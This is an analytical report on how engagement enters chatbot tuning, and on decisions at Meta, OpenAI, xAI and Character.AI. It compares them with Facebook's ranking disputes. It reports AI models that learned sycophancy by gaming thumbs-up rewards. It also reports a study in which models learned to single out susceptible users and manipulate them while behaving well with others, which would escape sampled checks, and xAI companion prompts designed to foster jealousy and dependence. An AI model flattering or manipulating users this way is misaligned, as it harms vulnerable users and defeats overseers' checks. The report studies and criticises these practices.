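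The profit account does not easily explain how Facebook handled the fixes that raised use in the long run. A company that cared only about profit would have run more long tests to learn that demoting clickbait raises use after two years. Hao can plausibly explain the political vetoes by the threat that hostile politicians posed to growth, but an account this flexible can explain almost any decision after the fact. Rival logics better explain the timing. Facebook gave more weight to the quality of news just after the 2020 election, when concern about public debate was at its height, and then let the change lapse.

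The three logics do not explain why engagement so often came out ahead, but Facebook's procedures explain much of it. Engagement was the one goal with a precise number ready for every meeting, and staff bonuses depended on it. Profit is also part of the explanation, since a company funded by advertising has good reason to build such procedures and little reason to replace them. But once the procedures exist, they can lead staff to reject a good fix without anyone choosing money over safety, and an AI developer that sells no advertising could adopt them too.

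## How does engagement enter the tuning of a chatbot?

To tune a chatbot using people's reactions, a developer can show them two answers to the same message and ask which they prefer, collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or record actions not meant as feedback, such as sending another message. The developer then usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these reactions and score new answers accordingly, and trains the chatbot to get high scores. It can also select for engagement without a reward model, by releasing whichever version people use most in an A/B test.

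Tuning for engagement is best documented in companion chatbots, because some of their developers openly aim for it. *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's March 2026 paper on its AI characters, gives the fullest account.

### How Meta trains its characters

Engagement is a statistic about many people over a week, so there is no formula that links it to the words in a single reply. Nie and colleagues therefore train reward models to estimate which replies are engaging. Each new version of the chatbot goes through roughly the same cycle:

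1. Meta logs conversations with the current version. It filters them for safety and privacy, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample.
2. Trained annotators read these conversations, or chat with a character themselves, and pick the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and formulaic replies, and rewrite poor ones.
3. Staff train reward models on the annotators' choices.
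4. A model writes several replies to each of a large set of recent user messages. The reward model scores them, and the best reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This step is called rejection sampling.
5. Staff train a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on these examples and on other material, including safety data. They then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.
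6. They evaluate the candidates internally and run a seven-day A/B test against the version in use.

The reward model in step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry method, a way of turning paired comparisons into scores that dates from 1952. Let x be the conversation so far, y₁ the reply the annotator chose and y₂ the one the annotator rejected. The model r gives each reply a score, and training minimises the loss

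L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that an annotator would choose y₁. If the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Reducing the loss therefore raises the scores of the kinds of reply annotators choose.

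The formula depends only on differences within a conversation, so scores from different conversations cannot be compared. As a result, when staff looked for difficult conversations by picking those with the lowest scores, they got long ones, and four times too many role-play and romantic ones. They switched to picking conversations in which the scores of different replies varied most.

The main reward still came from annotators' preferences. Meta asked annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, so this reward was itself an estimate of engagement, though it came from trained people rather than users' clicks. The estimate was also rough. By the end of 2024, the reward model agreed with annotators in about 75% of comparisons drawn from existing conversations and 65% of those from live chats, compared with 50% for random guessing.

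### What went wrong with users' clicks

Meta also trained models to predict five user signals recorded from real conversations: a further message within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the models that predicted a further message or a thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep. Meta uses their predictions as additional scores when it selects training examples in step 4, but not as rewards in reinforcement learning, which tends to exploit any flaw in a score.

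Nie and colleagues found several such flaws. Users often rate the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up gives long answers higher scores than useful clarifying questions. Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so the model learns to give those high scores. This can produce sycophancy even if nobody clicked because they liked the flattery. The mix of positive and negative ratings also differs between types of conversation, for example romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model can predict ratings from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. A user pleased with earlier replies may also give a poor one a thumbs-up.

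Continuation is also a flawed measure, because a user who writes back within ten minutes to complain about a mistake counts as continuing the conversation, just as an insult under a Facebook post counted as a comment.

### Eight tests and one failure

Meta judges each version by two measures. Breadth is the share of days in the test week on which a user talked to a character, averaged over all users in the group. Depth is the average amount of use, such as the number of messages sent, among people who used the characters at all:

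depth = total use / number of people with any use

The company needs both breadth, the share of people who send messages, and depth, the average number of messages each of them sends. Suppose 40 out of 100 people send 50 messages each. A new version then attracts ten more people, who send ten messages each. Breadth rises and the total goes from 2,000 messages to 2,100, but depth falls from 50 to 42.

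The table shows the results for the eight versions after the public launch. The last column gives the share of user conversations in which the reward model rated the new version's reply higher than the old one's. An asterisk marks a change that could be noise, because its 95% interval includes zero.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model prefers new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% |
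| 9 (September 2024) | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% |
| 10 (September 2024) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 (October 2024) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 (November 2024) | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 (February 2025) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 (March 2025) | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures. Their figures show six, because breadth fell slightly for version 8, and only four improved on both by more than noise could explain. The gains are still large. If they had all lasted and built on one another, the eight tests together would imply about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth, but one-week tests can't show that they lasted.

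Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and version 10 let characters add pictures without being asked. Meta also used A/B tests to choose between training methods. It switched reinforcement learning algorithms after a test in which the new one raised breadth by 1.5%. In another test, training on messages to the latest version instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%. So although users' clicks have only a small role in the reward, users' behaviour helps decide both how Meta trains the model and which model it releases.

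Version 12 failed because training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply that the reward model could not judge reliably. The reward model strongly preferred the new version's replies in user conversations, but preferred them only 43.7% of the time in conversations collected internally, and real users who talked to the characters talked to them less. Nie and colleagues concluded that the reward model should prefer a new version no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The basis for that limit is weak, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it in user conversations and were among the most successful. Version 14 came after Meta had adopted the limit.

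Meta noticed the problem because people used version 12 less. If the same flaw had made the characters more flattering and people had used them more, version 12 would have looked like a success in the tests.

### What Meta's safety checks cover

Automatic classifiers check characters, users' messages, the model's replies and the conversations used for training. People review characters that users report or that the classifiers are unsure about. Before release, a new version must pass automated evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The stated aims are fewer safety violations and fewer refusals of harmless requests, known as false refusals. Nie and colleagues publish no rates for safety violations, but their appendix shows the false refusal rate in user conversations falling from 48.8% to 20.4% between versions 9 and 15.

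They also report no measure of whether users become lonelier, depend on a character or would like to use it less, although they list well-being among the purposes of the conversations. Meta was already assigning users at random to different versions, so it could have surveyed the groups at little extra cost. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional harm often builds up over weeks, so checks on single replies miss it. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how common such harm is.

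The measures of tone have a similar limitation. The share of replies without a preachy tone rose from 76% to 95% between versions 4 and 11, and the share with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63% between versions 1 and 8. Many users probably welcomed both changes. But none of the published measures tests whether a character disagrees with a user who is wrong, so a thoroughly sycophantic model could do well on all of them.

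Results on other measures were mixed after tuning for engagement. Characters broke their creators' instructions in 26.6% of test replies in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8. However, version 7 scored 50.5% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from.

### The design compared with MSI

| Element | Facebook's feed under MSI | Meta's AI characters |
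|---|---|---|
| What the system scores | An existing post, for one user | A possible reply in one conversation |
| Main source of the score | Predicted likes, reactions, comments and reshares | Annotators' judgements of which reply is more engaging |
| Role of user signals | They make up most of the score | Predicted continuation and thumbs-up help to select training examples |
| Weights | Set by staff, such as 1 for a like and up to 30 for a comment | Not published |
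| Relationship between users | Friends' interactions counted for more than strangers' | No equivalent |
| Effect on other users | Downstream MSI added points for expected reshares and comments | No equivalent |
| When the score has its effect | Each time someone opens the feed | During training, so it changes the model |
| Measure of success | Largely the same points | Breadth and depth in a seven-day test |
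| Limit on optimisation | None on a post's score in 2019 | A target for how often the reward model prefers a new version |

The most useful difference is that Meta trains on one score and judges success by a separate measure, so its A/B tests exposed a mistake in the reward model within a week. But both concern engagement, so separating them protects Meta from training that fails to raise engagement without protecting users from engagement that is bad for them.

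### Earlier experiments

Chai, a companion chatbot company, did this before Meta. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment there. Researchers trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. The chatbot, a small model by today's standards, wrote several replies to each message, and the reward model discarded those with low scores before the user saw any. Without altering the chatbot itself, this method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30% in A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users.

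A year later, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) explained that Chai measured engagement separately because retention measures whether people return but not how captivated they are while they chat. The company estimated time spent per visiting user by counting a user as engaged at any moment close enough to one of their messages. It then divided the engaged share of the test group by that of the control group, so test users who struggled to stop chatting improved the result.

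In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. The training reliably produced manipulative and deceptive models. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

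Later evidence from real products supports part of that warning. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It concluded that this reward had helped weaken the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Meta kept predicted thumbs-up out of reinforcement learning because of the same weakness in thumbs-up signals. Neither company has reported a model that singled out susceptible users, but neither has published a test for this behavior.

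### User signals in general assistants

No developer of a general assistant has published an account as detailed as Meta's, so most of the evidence comes from short company statements and news reports. In December 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

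According to passages of the article that ziyunli quotes on a personal website, much of GPT-4o's popularity came from training on users' preferences. Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they preferred, then trained the model on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one person who had worked on the model saw "a 'wow' bump" on the dashboards that tracked daily users.

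These are unnamed employees' recollections, and the size of the bump is unknown, but they suggest how a general assistant can become more engaging without any reward for time spent or return visits. Users chose the answers they liked, training produced more like them, and more people came back. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

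General assistants sometimes write in ways that look like attempts to prolong a conversation. TechRadar, in *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*, reported that OpenAI was reducing "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Training a model on predictions of whether users will continue a conversation could produce such phrasing, but so could imitation of human writing. OpenAI has not published evidence of the cause.

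### Do people prefer sycophantic chatbots?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people like flattery, so tuning a chatbot for their approval is unlikely to remove it. Sycophancy was common in the eleven leading models tested, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

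They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and put their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

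The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The critical model's instructions, given in an earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have been avoiding harsh criticism as much as seeking flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral answers as agreement. The study also measured only whether participants said they intended to return, not whether they did.

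In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which. The neutral model's answers went through a second step that removed any validating language. When asked which model they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging model were more likely to call its advice objective.

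In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic model came to see it as almost as good a source of personal advice as friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral model (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The trial covered topics where flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

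The trial could not show whether sycophancy brings people back, because Ibrahim and colleagues scheduled 12 conversations and paid people to complete them. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, but this is only weak evidence against a large effect, since the payment gave everyone a reason to stay.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) shows how easily such studies can mislead. It tracked how much three groups relied on a model to interpret themselves and their relationships over three weeks, and a direct comparison found no difference between the groups' trends (p = 0.99). Reliance increased in all three groups, but the increase was statistically significant only in the group with a sycophantic model, which could be misread as evidence that flattery caused growing dependence.

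In the same paper, people favoured the original models' answers when asked only which answer they preferred at that moment. When the question asked them to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained models' answers more often, though not significantly more than half the time. Preference ratings therefore depend partly on the question, which developers can change.

Experiments support the claim that many people prefer sycophantic answers, at least to neutral or critical ones. It is less certain that sycophancy makes people return more often. The main evidence is OpenAI's rise in daily users, but training on user signals may also have made GPT-4o more pleasant or useful in other ways. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which it estimated could be about 100,000 people. Some were deeply attached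 to it, but the newer models were evidently good enough for most users.

### Emotional use and dependence

The largest study of emotional use involved a general assistant. For *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. The vast majority of conversations showed no signs of emotional engagement. Such signs were common only among a small group of heavy voice-mode users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

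The trial randomly varied features such as whether people typed or spoke and how engaging the voice was. The more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The second finding is a correlation, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

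Such a trial also can't rule out serious harm to a small share of users. Suppose a chatbot makes 2% of its users lonelier by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average moves by 0.01 standard deviations. With 500 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so the trial would almost certainly miss the effect. Yet if the chatbot had 100 million users, two million of them would be lonelier. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab make a similar point about averages and add that longer studies may be necessary. Their studies also excluded users who said they were under 18.

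Interviews can describe people whose experiences are lost in averages, but they can't show how common those experiences are. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 adults in the US who already used general assistants for emotional support. Most had started by using them for work, study or planning and moved on to personal matters without noticing. They valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged, often because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden friends. Several worried about dependence and one-sided validation but carried on because they had no good alternative.

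Vecchione and colleagues blame this partly on design that maximises engagement. Their interviews show how people use assistants but not how developers trained them, so they can't establish that cause. The interviews do show that users distinguish less clearly than developers between companion chatbots and general assistants. One remote worker, who had little contact with other people, sometimes relied on Anthropic's assistant Claude as a "pseudo friend".

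## Have AI developers already made similar decisions?

Several AI developers have had to choose between a chatbot that people would use more and one that their own staff or advisers thought safer. There is evidence that OpenAI, Meta and xAI each favoured the chatbot people would use more at least once, though the evidence about Meta is largely allegations in court. OpenAI has also dropped a feature that might have attracted users. The evidence is more limited than for Facebook, because nobody has leaked as many documents from an AI developer as Haugen did from Facebook. Most accounts rely on interviews with employees or on documents that a state's lawyers selected for a lawsuit.

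Caution can also have drawbacks other than making people use a product less. A developer that waits for another safety test loses time to its competitors, and one that reports a dangerous user to the police reduces that user's privacy. The fixes Facebook refused are a close precedent only for decisions where caution would have reduced use.

### OpenAI makes ChatGPT safer, then friendlier

A candidate update to GPT-4o that OpenAI staff called HH did better than the other candidates in A/B tests of how often users returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained.

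OpenAI withdrew the update quickly but went back only as far as a version from late March. Altman soon wrote that "the last couple of" updates, including the late March one, had been too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In this case, the company seems to have been protecting the model's abilities more than its popularity.

A more thorough fix came in August with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o did, but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found an improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Good advice to such a person would often be to use ChatGPT less,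 so safety and engagement conflict most directly here, though the MIT finding doesn't show that OpenAI neglected the problem on purpose.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o, but it restored the model for paying customers within days. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o to decide when to retire it. How long OpenAI kept a model known for flattery therefore depended at least partly on how many people used it.

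In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, and he promised that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. The same month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the message, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

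This is the closest known parallel at OpenAI to Facebook's decisions. A senior manager treated users' cool response to a safer model as an urgent problem, and the company set a growth target at the same time. But no one has reported that OpenAI removed a specific safeguard to reach the target. People can dislike a model's tone for reasons unrelated to safety, and a warmer model need not be sycophantic. OpenAI also updated the model that October to recognise users in distress more reliably, so it was adding protections while it tried to win users back.

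OpenAI's own figures suggest that it could have protected the most vulnerable people without giving up much growth. After GPT-5's release, the company's safety staff estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. If all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, the loss would have been about a seventieth of the memo's 5% growth target. Protecting users conflicted with growth because OpenAI had changed the tone for everyone, including people who were in no danger and liked the old tone.

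This resembles Tom Cunningham's argument against blanket demotions at Facebook. It has the same weakness, because a targeted fix only works if the company can identify the right cases. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. If a tenth of users need a less validating model, protecting them could mean giving up far more growth.

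OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests. A week earlier, during a live podcast with Altman, the host said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving. The protesters objected partly to guardrails in GPT-5.2 that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o, and OpenAI kept those guardrails. But OpenAI lost little usage by retiring the old model, because very few users still chose it each day and the company had taken complaints about lost warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The Decoder reported that same month that Altman had told staff ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. OpenAI was willing to disappoint a small, devoted group while the product as a whole was doing well, but that is weak evidence of what it would do if a safety change threatened overall growth.

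### Pressure to move fast

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues add that Altman wanted side projects such as the Sora video generator paused for eight weeks. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said OpenAI was trying to improve its models faster in certain areas.

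Much of this was pressure from competitors, above all Google, to improve and release models faster. Such pressure can shorten safety testing even at a company that ignores how often people return. The code red was also partly about engagement, since Altman asked for better use of user signals. According to a second-hand account in The Mainstream (2026), this meant relying more on one-click feedback from ordinary users and less on professional reviewers.

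Pressure to launch quickly and pressure to keep users returning can affect the same launch. When OpenAI released HH, its staff had not finished developing tests for sycophancy. The company could have prevented the mistake by waiting for the tests, which would have delayed the launch, or by releasing a less flattering candidate at once, which would have reduced return visits. There is no information in the published accounts about whether anyone proposed waiting, so there is better evidence that return visits influenced the decision than that haste did.

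Other disputes at OpenAI concerned privacy. In June 2025 about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police about a user who had described gun violence. The Decoder reports that managers chose not to. Months later that user became the police's main suspect in a school shooting. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says staff wanted the company to refer more than its usual 15 to 30 cases a year, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy. As with HH, management overruled worried staff, but reporting a handful of people to the police would not have noticeably affected use.

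### Meta's companions for minors

The most serious accusations against Meta come from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes internal messages that the state filed in court. The messages date from early 2024, when Meta released its companion chatbots. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations and refused to set reasonable limits on sexual conversations with children.

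In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic companions who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. The documents suggest that Zuckerberg sided with them on this point. According to a message from February, he thought Meta should block such companions and also block explicit conversations with at least its younger teenage users.

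He seems to have wanted fewer limits elsewhere. According to the summary of a 20 February meeting, he believed Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". In March one employee told another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The two also wrote that staff were working on romantic chatbots that minors would be allowed to use.

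Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He correctly pointed out that even the selected documents show Zuckerberg giving instructions to protect younger users, but this doesn't address the message about parental controls. The evidence for that refusal is weaker than for the refusal to remove downstream MSI, because Stepanov had briefed Zuckerberg herself. The employee who wrote about parental controls was repeating what other managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision, and the filing contains no message that Zuckerberg wrote.

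It is also unclear whether engagement was the reason. None of the messages quoted in the report mentions a metric or a predicted drop in use. The closest is an email from Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, who feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked. He evidently expected high demand, but his email doesn't show that Zuckerberg allowed romantic chatbots to meet that demand.

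Meta changed course only after the press exposed its policies. In August 2025 Reuters reported internal guidelines that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the document was in error. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that a representative described the passages as hypotheticals, not actual policy. Meta promised better parental controls in October, and in January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

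That removal was a safety measure that reduced use more than parental controls would have, since many parents would presumably have left the characters on. If the employee's account is right, Meta refused parental controls in March 2024 and had to remove the characters 22 months later.

### xAI's measure of attention

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pursued engagement more openly. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, drew on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X. After Musk returned to the company full-time in May 2025, he championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. It measured how long people spent talking to the chatbot Grok.

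Weeks later xAI released Ani, a sexualised companion. In written instructions, which the reporters obtained from Grok's website and verified, xAI told the model to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. It told other companions to create a connection that would leave users "wanting more", and to ask a fun question or tell a random story if the conversation stalled. This evidence is unusually direct because xAI specified the emotional tactics, whereas Meta stated only the general goal of engagement for its characters.

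Two people told the reporters that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images, and struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. In December xAI built its image editor into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refused to produce anything illegal. The companies did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

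Grok's average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January 2026, compared with the same period in December. The scandal may have caused much of that rise by making Grok famous. xAI then restricted image generation to paying customers and blocked some kinds of images where they were illegal. It also advertised new safety jobs.

Unlike Facebook, xAI by this account had hardly anyone in a position to propose fixes, so even a complete leak of its documents might show few cases where it rejected one. Google appears mainly as the competitor that OpenAI feared, and there is too little public evidence to judge how it makes these choices for Gemini.

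### When developers accepted less use

OpenAI's planned "adult mode" shows that a company can abandon a feature meant to please users. The plan would have reversed a 2021 ban, which followed an internal argument about Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. Some employees thought the app manipulated lonely people, while others thought adults should decide for themselves. Altman announced the mode in October 2025 for release that December. OpenAI postponed it and, in March 2026, shelved it indefinitely.

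The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which engineers found hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that the company's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan. The age check mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With some 100 million underage users a week, it could have let through as many as 12 million.

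OpenAI has said it will wait for long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before releasing an adult mode for ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a less principled reason for an earlier delay, that other work mattered more to more users. The mode still had no release date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

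This is good evidence that objections can stop a product at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company will give up engagement for safety, because nobody was using the feature yet and investors expected little from it. Facebook's integrity teams had a harder case to make, since they were asking managers to give up comments and visits the company already had.

Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, did give up existing use. In autumn 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit to zero by 25 November. The decision was not spontaneous, since regulators, safety experts and parents had already raised concerns. The company has not said how much use it lost. Still, banning a whole age group goes much further than the fixes Facebook's staff proposed, most of which would have changed only the order of posts.

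OpenAI took a milder approach to teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version without romantic language or any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. This should make attachment less likely. It also applies by default, which matters because few people hid their like counts when Facebook's parent company made Project Daisy optional. But in October Common Sense Media found that some of the promised guardrails did not work (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). A safeguard that often fails also does little to reduce use, so the launch alone doesn't show how much use OpenAI was willing to give up.

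### Which of Facebook's dynamics recur?

The table compares the six features of Facebook's decision-making with what is known about AI developers.

| Dynamic at Facebook | Among AI developers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use was easier to measure than harm | Recurring | OpenAI tracked return visits years before it looked for signs of distress |
| Fixes had to prove more than growth changes | Partly recurring | OpenAI set aside break reminders for months |
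| Disputes went to one executive | Partly recurring | "Mark decision" at Meta (alleged), Musk's role at xAI |
| Several departments could veto a fix | Without evidence | At OpenAI, objections from several groups helped stop a growth feature |
| Managers weakened fixes instead of refusing them | Partly recurring | Zuckerberg's reported wish for looser limits on companions |
| Sponsors and staff left | Partly recurring | Three senior departures at xAI, for unknown reasons |

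OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalls that some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. OpenAI did not study users' emotional attachment until autumn 2024. In spring 2025 its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. It also had no finished test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

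The gap has narrowed since. OpenAI now uses AI models to review millions of conversations for misbehaviour, and says they find some problems that users seem not to notice. Facebook had nothing comparable in 2018. But finding a problem is only useful if someone can act on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. OpenAI says that "a small team" reviews threats to harm other people. Cox (2026), *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that the company also has people read chats to improve its models. Without knowing how many people do each job, we cannot say which one OpenAI gives priority.

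**Burden of proof.** After OpenAI's month-long study with MIT found that the heaviest users were doing worst, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI did not return to the idea until months later, when reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

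The critics had a point, since the finding about heavy users was only a correlation. But OpenAI could have settled the question by testing the reminders on some of its users, much as it tested HH. Its staff treated the lack of strong evidence as a reason to do nothing about long sessions. About a month after the study appeared, they released HH even though the team responsible for tone had doubts it could not quantify. In both cases, OpenAI was uncertain about harm and made the choice that favoured more use.

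In a later, less one-sided example, OpenAI reported in 2026 on a feature that gives ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context. Safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The company also sensibly checked whether the feature made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference. We don't know what OpenAI would have done if users had preferred the less safe version, which is the situation in which Facebook turned fixes down.

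Decisions about chatbots at Meta and xAI appear to have depended partly on one executive at each company. If the messages in the New Mexico case are accurate, Meta's managers invoked Zuckerberg's name to end an argument about parental controls, much as Facebook's managers had done in arguments about ranking. At xAI, Musk promoted the engagement metric himself. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with him, also said he often showed her his messages to engineers about changing Grok's tone. At OpenAI, Altman set priorities for the whole company with the code red, but it isn't clear from the published accounts of HH who made the final decision.

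**Vetoes.** At Facebook, the public policy department often blocked integrity work. In Meta's chatbot dispute the roles were reversed, as Clegg and the child safety staff wanted stricter limits and the product side resisted. OpenAI's adult mode suggests that when many people can object to a change, the existing product or policy tends to survive. At Facebook that was a feed ranked by engagement, and at OpenAI it was a ban on erotica. Internal review can therefore protect users or expose them to harm, depending on what the company already does.

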